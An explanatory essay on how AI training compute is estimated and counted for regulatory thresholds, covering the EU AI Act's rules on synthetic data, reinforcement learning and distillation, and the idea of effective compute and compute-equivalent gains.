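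The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which contradicts the main text. The two means are nearly equal when the estimates are close, but the choice can matter near a threshold. Suppose the invented model's developer counts operations correctly and gets 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but mistakenly uses the sparsity speed in the hardware formula and gets 1.44 × 10^25. The geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. Both are wrong, because the correct figure is 7.2 × 10^24. Averaging makes sense when both estimates are equally trustworthy, but when they differ by a factor of two it is better to find the mistake.

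Researchers also disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations from the design whenever it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, covers any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their designs or dataset sizes. A regulator can ask for the measured utilisation, which removes Epoch AI's main objection. But if the developer reports MFU, that figure comes from its own operation count, so it doesn't give the regulator an independent check on that count. The chip-hours still give an upper limit that doesn't depend on the developer's count.

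### When neither method works

Some developers publish neither the design nor the chip-hours, but rumours can sometimes supply the missing figures. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and say that large runs usually last two to four months. With utilisation between 30% and 50%, these figures give a range of 1.2 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the reported number of chips is correct.

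For other models, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, using a separate S-shaped curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks. To check the method, it hides some of the scores and sees whether the estimates stay reasonable. Where possible, it also considers what it knows about the developer's chips. The curves are least informative near their flat ends, where a small difference in score can mean a large difference in compute.

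These estimates assume that the secretive developer's methods are about as good as those of the models used to fit the curve. For leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Suppose a model used 2 × 10^24 FLOP but matched the scores of older models that used 10^25 because its methods were better. The curve would give 10^25 FLOP, five times the true figure. In effect, the method estimates the model's effective compute rather than its training compute.

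This is why Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how scores depend on compute. The model in the example would land exactly on the old curve because its compute figure came from that curve. Adding many models like it would make the relationship look tighter than it is and hide the improvement in methods that effective compute is supposed to measure.

Epoch AI's confidence grades depend on how much of an estimate is guesswork. The last column applies each grade's 90% interval to an estimate of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

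| Grade | Interval | Typical case | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | The developer reports compute, or only utilisation is a guess | 2.4 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | The number format is unknown too | 7.2 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses | 2.3 × 10^23 to 2.2 × 10^26 |

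MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. These missing details could change the compute estimate fourfold, so it gets a lower grade. GPT-4 gets the lowest grade because its estimate relies on second-hand reports.

Each model gets one grade covering its compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the most uncertain of the three determines the grade. A model can therefore get a low grade even when its compute figure is good.

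## Which computation belongs in the total

Counting operations, whether from the model's design or from the chips, requires first deciding which computation to include. This decision mattered little when pretraining took nearly all of the compute. Developers now also use models to write training text, and use reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts at tasks. Whether the total includes this computation can determine whether a law applies to a model.

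The invented model's pretraining on 12 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that 1.5 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, and that the developer selected them as the best quarter of 6 trillion tokens generated by a 200-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so generating all 6 trillion took 2 × 200 billion × 6 trillion = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. After pretraining, the invented model generated another 1 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and trained on all of them. Each of those tokens takes eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it, which adds 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

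The total depends on the rule. All figures in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Pretraining | Writing synthetic data | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Only the samples kept | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Erben and colleagues | 7.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

Only the Commission's rule puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

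### The EU's thresholds and definitions

The European Commission counts training compute differently for each of its two thresholds. It normally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as a general-purpose model if it can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. For that threshold, the Commission counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

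The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, but training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the number of parameters. Among its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million exceeds it because it trained on eleven times as many tokens.

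The developer of a model above the higher threshold must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must estimate the total before pretraining starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply evidence. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

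Estimates need to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. If the invented model's true total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, an honest estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 would just meet that standard, and the developer would have no reason to notify anyone. The margin covers uncertainty and doesn't allow a developer to leave out the synthetic data on purpose. Notifications give two significant figures, so a developer who got the total exactly right would report 1.0 × 10^25, and the model would appear to be exactly at the threshold.

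### The experts' alternative

Erben and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of outside experts advising the Commission, proposed a different test. It counts only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating attempts in reinforcement learning counts because they come from the current model and lose much of their value once it changes. Generating ordinary synthetic text does not count, because a developer can store the text and train any number of other models on it.

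This table compares the two rules. Some entries are inferences from the general rule, because neither document covers every case.

| Computation | European Commission (10^25 threshold) | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Doesn't count if reusable |
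| Writing public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if reusable |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Counts only if it learns together with the main model |
| Models merged into the final one | All count | Each separate piece of training counts once |
| Evaluations | Don't count | Don't count |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count |

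The experts would also not require developers to track minor techniques in detail if together they use less than 20% of the total. If developers could also leave these techniques out of the reported figure, a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported at just over 9.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because compute thresholds work in factors of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but not for one near a threshold.

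### Synthetic data and discarded samples

The European Commission illustrates its rule on discarded samples with a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The developer has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. The total therefore depends on how selective the developer is. If the invented model's developer had kept a tenth of the synthetic text instead of a quarter, it would have needed to generate 15 trillion tokens to keep the same 1.5 trillion. Generating them would have taken 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.4 × 10^25. The model would have trained on the same number of tokens, though presumably better ones.

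The main objection to counting the compute behind synthetic data is that nobody can trace it. Erben and colleagues make this case, and their guidance builds on that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Auditors can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers that developers use in fine-tuning, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Developers also discard between 0% and 99% of their samples, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample. And a rule that counts synthetic data could treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data.

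Most of these problems disappear when the developer generated the data itself. It knows which model it ran and can log every token, including the discarded ones, so it doesn't need a standard compute estimate per sample. Nor does it need to know how much compute went into training the generating model, because the Commission doesn't count that. The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate public datasets such as UltraFeedback, on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. It had little choice but to count synthetic data generation in some form, because recital 111 of the AI Act lists it among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, although their own rule excludes most of the compute used to generate synthetic data.

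The objection is much stronger for private data that a developer buys. The buyer may not know the size of the model that generated the data or how many samples the seller discarded, and would need the seller's help to make an estimate accurate to 30%. The Commission makes no exception for this case. The rule is also hard to enforce, because no one can tell from a finished model how much text its developer generated and discarded.

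The exemption for public data also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. The invented model's developer could apparently cut the total from 1.04 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its dataset, without changing the model. Competitors would get the data too, which may be enough to put most companies off. The Commission gives no method for dividing the compute used to generate private data when a company trains several models on it, so presumably each model's total includes all of it.

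### Reinforcement learning and AlphaGo Zero

In reinforcement learning, generating the training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, is the extreme case. It learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search explored where those moves might lead, running the network about 1,600 times. The search produced a better estimate of which move to play, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict that estimate directly.

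Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move takes 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it takes 10^11, a ratio of about 540. Generating a move takes 1,600 forward passes, and training on a position takes about as many operations as three forward passes, so the expected ratio is about 530. Counting only the training would miss more than 99.8% of the compute. The experts count all of it, because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them.

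For language models, training usually takes more compute than writing the text they train on. Writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so a model would have to write about 1,600 tokens for every one it trained on to match AlphaGo Zero's ratio of writing compute to training compute. Developers often have a model try the same problem many times and train it on only some of the attempts, which raises writing's share of the compute. If the invented model wrote 10 trillion tokens and trained on 1 trillion of them, reinforcement learning would take 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 0.8 × 10^24, and writing would account for most of the total.

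Under the Commission's rule, the discarded attempts should count, by analogy with its example of the 100 samples. The experts' position is less clear. Their annex lets developers exclude outputs that are never used to update the model, which would seem to cover discarded attempts. But they count all of AlphaGo Zero's search, although most of the positions it explored never became training examples. Under their rule, the invented model's total would be either 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP without the discarded attempts or 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP with them.

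### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a model (the student) trains on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher). Neither rule counts the compute used to train the teacher, which can be large. If the 200-billion-parameter model that generated the invented model's synthetic data had trained on 12 trillion tokens, its pretraining would have taken 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding that would raise the invented model's total to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

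One reason to leave a teacher model's training compute out of a student's total is that one teacher can serve any number of students, so adding the full amount to each student's total would count the same operations many times. Dividing it among the students would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training compute contributes to the quality of its data. However, leaving it out means the student's total omits some of the compute needed to produce the student, which can make distillation look like a gain in efficiency.

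The student often learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, called soft labels, and not just from finished text. Erben and colleagues count the computation used to run the teacher and produce soft labels. Their own test doesn't clearly support this, because the labels depend on the student only when the teacher labels text that the student has just written. If the teacher labels a fixed set of texts instead, a developer could store the labels and reuse them for another model. The Commission's general rule would probably count the teacher's forward passes in both cases, unless the resulting data is public.

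The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. If a helper model is already trained, the experts count only the compute used to run it. They do count the training compute of a helper that learns together with the main model, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

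Value functions often learn alongside the main model in the same way. If the invented model's developer trained a value function with 100 billion parameters on all 1 trillion reinforcement-learning tokens, that training would take 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This compute should count under the experts' test, though it doesn't under the Commission's rule. It would raise the model's total under the experts' rule from 8.0 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the Commission's 1.04 × 10^25.

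### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. The Commission includes the compute used to train all the combined parameters. Erben and colleagues add that any training the models share should count only once. If a developer makes two copies of the invented model after pretraining, fine-tunes each with 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP on different data, and averages them, the total is 7.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the full history of each copy would give 15.4 × 10^24 FLOP, because it would count the shared 7.2 × 10^24 twice.

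The rules differ when a developer starts a mixture-of-experts model from several separately trained models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. Under the Commission's rule the total is 10^26 FLOP, because all ten sets of parameters went into the result. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could use this to hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but say there is no evidence of anyone doing so. If the models stay separate and a router only chooses which one answers, they would not add the models' compute together.

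### Evaluations and failed experiments

Neither rule counts the compute used for evaluations or for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These tests measure the model without improving it, and counting them would penalise developers for testing more. If a developer trained the model on the results, that training would count.

Failed experiments are a much bigger exclusion, because labs use so much compute on them. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons that humans learn, such as compute for research that leads to a more efficient training method. Erben and colleagues also exclude abandoned training runs, because they see them as contributing to general knowledge rather than to a particular model. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a developer used in the course of creating a model.

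The Commission's exclusion is worded as if people read the results of an experiment and decide what to do next. It is unclear how it applies when an AI agent runs the experiments and adjusts the next training run itself. A strict reading would include those experiments in the total, since no human learned from them. But the reason for leaving them out seems just as good when the agent does the learning.

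### Models that someone else modifies

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after pretraining starts as work on the same model, so a model can cross the threshold months after release. When a different company modifies the model, that company normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that exceeds that share has to document only its own changes and the data it used, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the heavier duties.

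The Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on a given number of tokens takes more compute in a larger model. A modest change to a large model would exceed a fixed limit, while a drastic change to a small one would stay below it. For the hypothetical model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of that compute is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train all its parameters on another 5.8 trillion tokens.

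If the modifying company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which hardly changes the limit in this example. For other general-purpose models, it is only 3.3 × 10^22. Suppose the invented model's total were 8.0 × 10^24, below the higher threshold, and its developer kept the number of training tokens secret. A company that could work out the total could train the model on 4.4 trillion more tokens before becoming responsible for it, but a company that couldn't would reach its limit after 56 billion, about one-eightieth as many.

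The one-third rule also treats the same work differently depending on who does it. If the original developer of that 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP model added 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model would cross 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have to notify the Commission. Another company could add the same amount and stay under a third of the original compute, so by this criterion it would take on no duties as a provider.

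### California, New York and research databases

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or teacher models, so developers have to decide for themselves whether it covers them. The invented model is far below the threshold under any interpretation.

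The gap could matter for larger models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. If a model falls just below that threshold, its status under the Californian law could depend on whether the compute used to generate its synthetic data counts as part of the training run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same figure of 10^26 operations and a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, which avoided the need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

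Researchers can avoid some of these choices by recording each part on its own. Epoch AI's database has one field for fine-tuning compute and another for the base model, so users can add the fine-tuning compute to the base model's training compute or study the two separately. But a law needs a single total to compare with its threshold.

### What changed in 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by fining their developers. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

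The threshold seems not to have changed during the year. In February, the Commission included a review of it among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had meanwhile postponed work on its criteria for designating other models as a systemic risk, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. By April it had not committed to a new threshold, though experts and EU governments had asked for one and dozens of models were about to pass the old one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July the EU amended the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect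 bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which makes it hard to plan around a fixed threshold. With a higher threshold, the rules on which computation to count would no longer matter for the invented model, but the same disputes would arise for models trained with ten times as much compute.

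### How large post-training has become

Most developers don't publish how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training, and the available figures vary widely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B (2024) took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 used in pretraining. They guessed the fine-tuning batch size from the one used in pretraining, but fine-tuning batches are usually smaller, so the true share may be lower.

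Reinforcement learning has since raised post-training's share of compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, or a quarter as much as pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. If that is right, counting only Grok 4's pretraining would miss about half the total. For the invented model, reinforcement learning takes 11% as much compute as pretraining, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2.

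A small share of compute can make a noticeable difference. Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, went through preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. They cite a rise in average test scores from 58.2 to 61.2 from this kind of tuning. No one would expect 0.001% more pretraining to produce that gain.

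Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on the unit. It requires the model to generate text one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token, so they spend more of their time idle than in pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore takes up a larger share of chip-hours than of operations. DeepSeek's 10% figure refers to cost, so the share in FLOP was probably lower.

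## Effective compute defined

Effective compute is the compute that a fixed older recipe would need to match a model's performance. The recipe is everything about training except its scale, including the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and usually the data. Suppose the invented model, whose pretraining took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, performs as well as a model trained with the older recipe using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The invented model's effective compute is then 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the newer recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

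### Two curves and the distance between them

A graph of performance against training compute can show the gain from a newer recipe. The horizontal axis, compute, is logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal factors. A rising curve shows the performance that the older recipe, called the reference recipe, reaches at each amount of compute. The newer recipe's curve lies above and to the left. A horizontal line at the invented model's performance crosses the newer curve at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the reference curve at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The distance between the two crossings represents the gain, a factor of five, which is always about 0.7 of the distance from one power of ten to the next.

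The curves may not be parallel, so the gain can change from one level of performance to another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function f of the reference recipe's compute C:

new recipe at compute C/f(C) matches reference recipe at compute C

In the example, f(3.6 × 10^25) = 5. Effective compute follows from the gain, as Epoch AI puts it:

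effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

For a model that uses the reference recipe, the gain is 1 and effective compute equals training compute. This makes effective compute a poor guide to how quickly ability grows with compute. A similar measure in reinforcement learning has the same problem. Game scores don't rise smoothly with compute, so Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced each score with the least compute that a family of models needs to reach it. On that scale, the family's best results lie on a straight line by definition. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses a variant of Elo, the chess rating system.

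### From AlexNet to the compute-equivalent gain

The idea goes back to an OpenAI paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The paper's version of AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four, with about half as many operations per image, so it needed 44 times less compute.

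The figure of 44 depends partly on training choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30. The researchers also made the newer networks' updates shrink more smoothly during training, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. In translation, a newer design needed 61 times less compute than one from three years earlier.

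Hernandez and Brown also used the term effective compute, for the compute that the models of 2012 would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018 with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no better methods. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over that period, and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's performance, so they multiplied the two figures to get 7.5 million. This assumes that a gain measured on a small image network also held for the largest runs of 2018. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a similar product for language models, a 22-billion-fold rise since 2014, and attributes slightly under two thirds of the scaling to physical compute.

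The name "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. A ten-point rise on a maths test and a ten-point rise on a knowledge test are hard to compare, so they converted both into training compute:

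1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C and no improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to reach the higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The estimates of compute gains come from published results, not new experiments, and are often only lower bounds. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, called a verifier, picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

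A compute-equivalent gain combines savings in compute and data into one number, so it can't be used to tell which of them the better method saved. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) separates advances that use compute more efficiently from those that use data more efficiently, and finds mostly the former in image recognition.

### Four choices behind every figure

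A compute-equivalent gain is meaningful only when four choices are specified: the reference recipe, the performance measure, the scale of the comparison and the rule for counting raw compute. The table changes one choice at a time for the invented model. The gains are made up, except the last, which follows from the European Commission's counting rule.

| What changes | Gain | Effective compute (FLOP) |
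|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Reference: an older recipe that needs three times as much compute | 15 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Yardstick: a maths test that suits the new recipe | 20 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Scale: a gain taken from small experiments | 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Raw compute: the Commission's total of 1.04 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

In Hernandez and Brown's measurements, the gain depends heavily on which model is the reference. At AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-b0's gain is 44 over AlexNet, 61 over VGG-11, 10 over GoogLeNet and only 1.8 over the best version of ShuffleNet. A badly trained reference also inflates the gain. Davidson and colleagues first put the gain from step-by-step reasoning above 9 on many benchmarks, using Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training data for its size. With better-trained models from Anthropic, they got gains of 1.2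 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of the drop came from the choice of tasks, since few of the eight involved maths.

Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers with the formulas left intact. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain in effective compute at 5 times on GSM8k, a set of maths word problems, and 1,700 times on the harder MATH benchmark. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high because they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Even so, the gain varies too much between benchmarks for one number to summarise it.

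Loss is a smoother measure. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses it, so a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss on a fixed collection of web text with half the compute. But loss doesn't capture what post-training adds, and it can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a combined index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index gives each model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and a model should score about 50% when the two are equal. It covers a much wider range of ability than any single benchmark, but it treats ability as one quantity, so a gain calculated from it averages over differences between tasks. For example, several Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and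 worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken.

Researchers usually measure gains in small experiments and apply them to large models, which works only if the gain is the same at both scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, and found a gain of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

When the gain varies with compute, its value also depends on which recipe's compute is held fixed. Suppose the new recipe at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP matches the reference recipe at 3.6 × 10^25, but needs 1.8 × 10^24 to match the reference recipe at 7.2 × 10^24. The gain at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP is 5 if the new recipe's compute is held fixed and 4 if the reference recipe's is. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as equally valid.

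The Commission's rule, used in the last row of the table, gives a smaller gain but the same effective compute. Effective compute is what the reference recipe would need, and the rule doesn't change that if the reference recipe uses no synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Multiplying the Commission's total by the original gain of 5 would mix two counting rules and wrongly give 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Conventions that change both recipes' counts by the same factor, such as counting a multiply-add as one operation, don't affect the gain. Leaving out a teacher model's training compute does affect it if only the new recipe uses distillation.

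### Less compute or more ability

If the gain is 5 at every scale, a developer using the new recipe can match the reference recipe's 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP model with only 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP, or use the full 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to get a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the reference recipe. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the reduction in compute the access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and calls the improvement with the same compute the performance effect. On the graph, the access effect is the horizontal distance between the curves and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

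The same proportional gain in effective compute can lower loss by very different amounts at different scales. With the Chinchilla formula as the reference recipe, a fivefold gain at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP lowers the predicted loss from 1.853 to 1.818. At a ten-thousandth of that compute, the same gain lowers it from 2.36 to 2.21, about four times as much.

The same applies over time. At 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a first fivefold gain would lower the loss by 0.036, a second by 0.028 and a third by 0.022. Progress would look steady if measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, but would appear to slow if measured by the loss at a fixed amount of compute. The difference is extreme when performance is near its ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Better methods can still reduce the compute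 these programs need, but can hardly make them more accurate.

The two rates can also differ because they are measured at different scales. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. It can rely on the outputs of stronger models, which don't help the strongest model in the same way. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence that the leading models are improving as fast.

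### Abilities the reference recipe never reaches

Sometimes the reference curve levels off below the new model's performance, so the horizontal line never meets the curve. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain may then be undefined. VGG-11 comes close to this case. It needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy AlexNet reached, so its gain there is below 1. But VGG-11 reached 86.8%, against AlexNet's 79.0% in the same comparison, and AlexNet's curve has no point at that higher accuracy to compare with.

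Tools raise the same difficulty, because a language model with no browser can't look anything up on the web, however much compute was used to train it. For such tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead of with a bare model. Hernandez and Brown recommend studying the whole graph when the comparison gives an "astronomical" number.

The gain also fails as a measure when extra compute makes the reference recipe worse. On Aqua, a test of reasoning with numbers, a 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than a 52-billion-parameter one. The method of Davidson and colleagues then put the gain from step-by-step reasoning at 0.05, which would mean that reasoning did great harm. They call this estimate meaningless, and reasoning in fact raised the larger model's score by more than ten percentage points.

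Even a well-defined gain can refer to a training run that nobody could carry out. If the invented model had a gain of 1,000, the matching reference run would need about 530 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla formula, 44 times the invented model's 12 trillion. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that the compute implied by a very large gain may be "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text for the run. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but it would probably change the reference curve.

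### Methods that save time but not operations

FlashAttention is a faster way to calculate attention. Ordinary software writes the whole grid of comparisons between tokens to the chip's main memory and reads it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the grid in blocks that fit in a small, fast memory next to the processors, and recalculates parts of it in the backward pass instead of storing them. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, measured both methods on a GPT-2 model.

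| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention calculates exactly the same result as standard attention, so the model learns the same from each token. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1 if recomputation isn't counted, and slightly below 1 if it is. Yet attention runs almost six times as fast, and Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast overall.

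FlashAttention raises effective compute by increasing the training compute rather than the gain, because higher utilisation lets a developer carry out more operations on the same chips in the same time. It also makes longer texts practical, which can improve the model itself. With sequences of 16,000 tokens, Dao and colleagues trained the first transformer to beat chance on the Path-X test.

Researchers can capture savings in time directly by comparing costs instead of operations. Pilz and colleagues do this by measuring performance per dollar, which reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods. The two kinds of comparison can give very different results. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, had fallen tenfold in four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same level 184-fold in less than a year.

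### Methods that use more compute per answer

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so part of their improvement comes from compute used after training, which training totals don't include. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, it compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later 3.7 Sonnet, running 3.7 both with and without extended thinking. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to a total gain of roughly 10, or about a factor of three each. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

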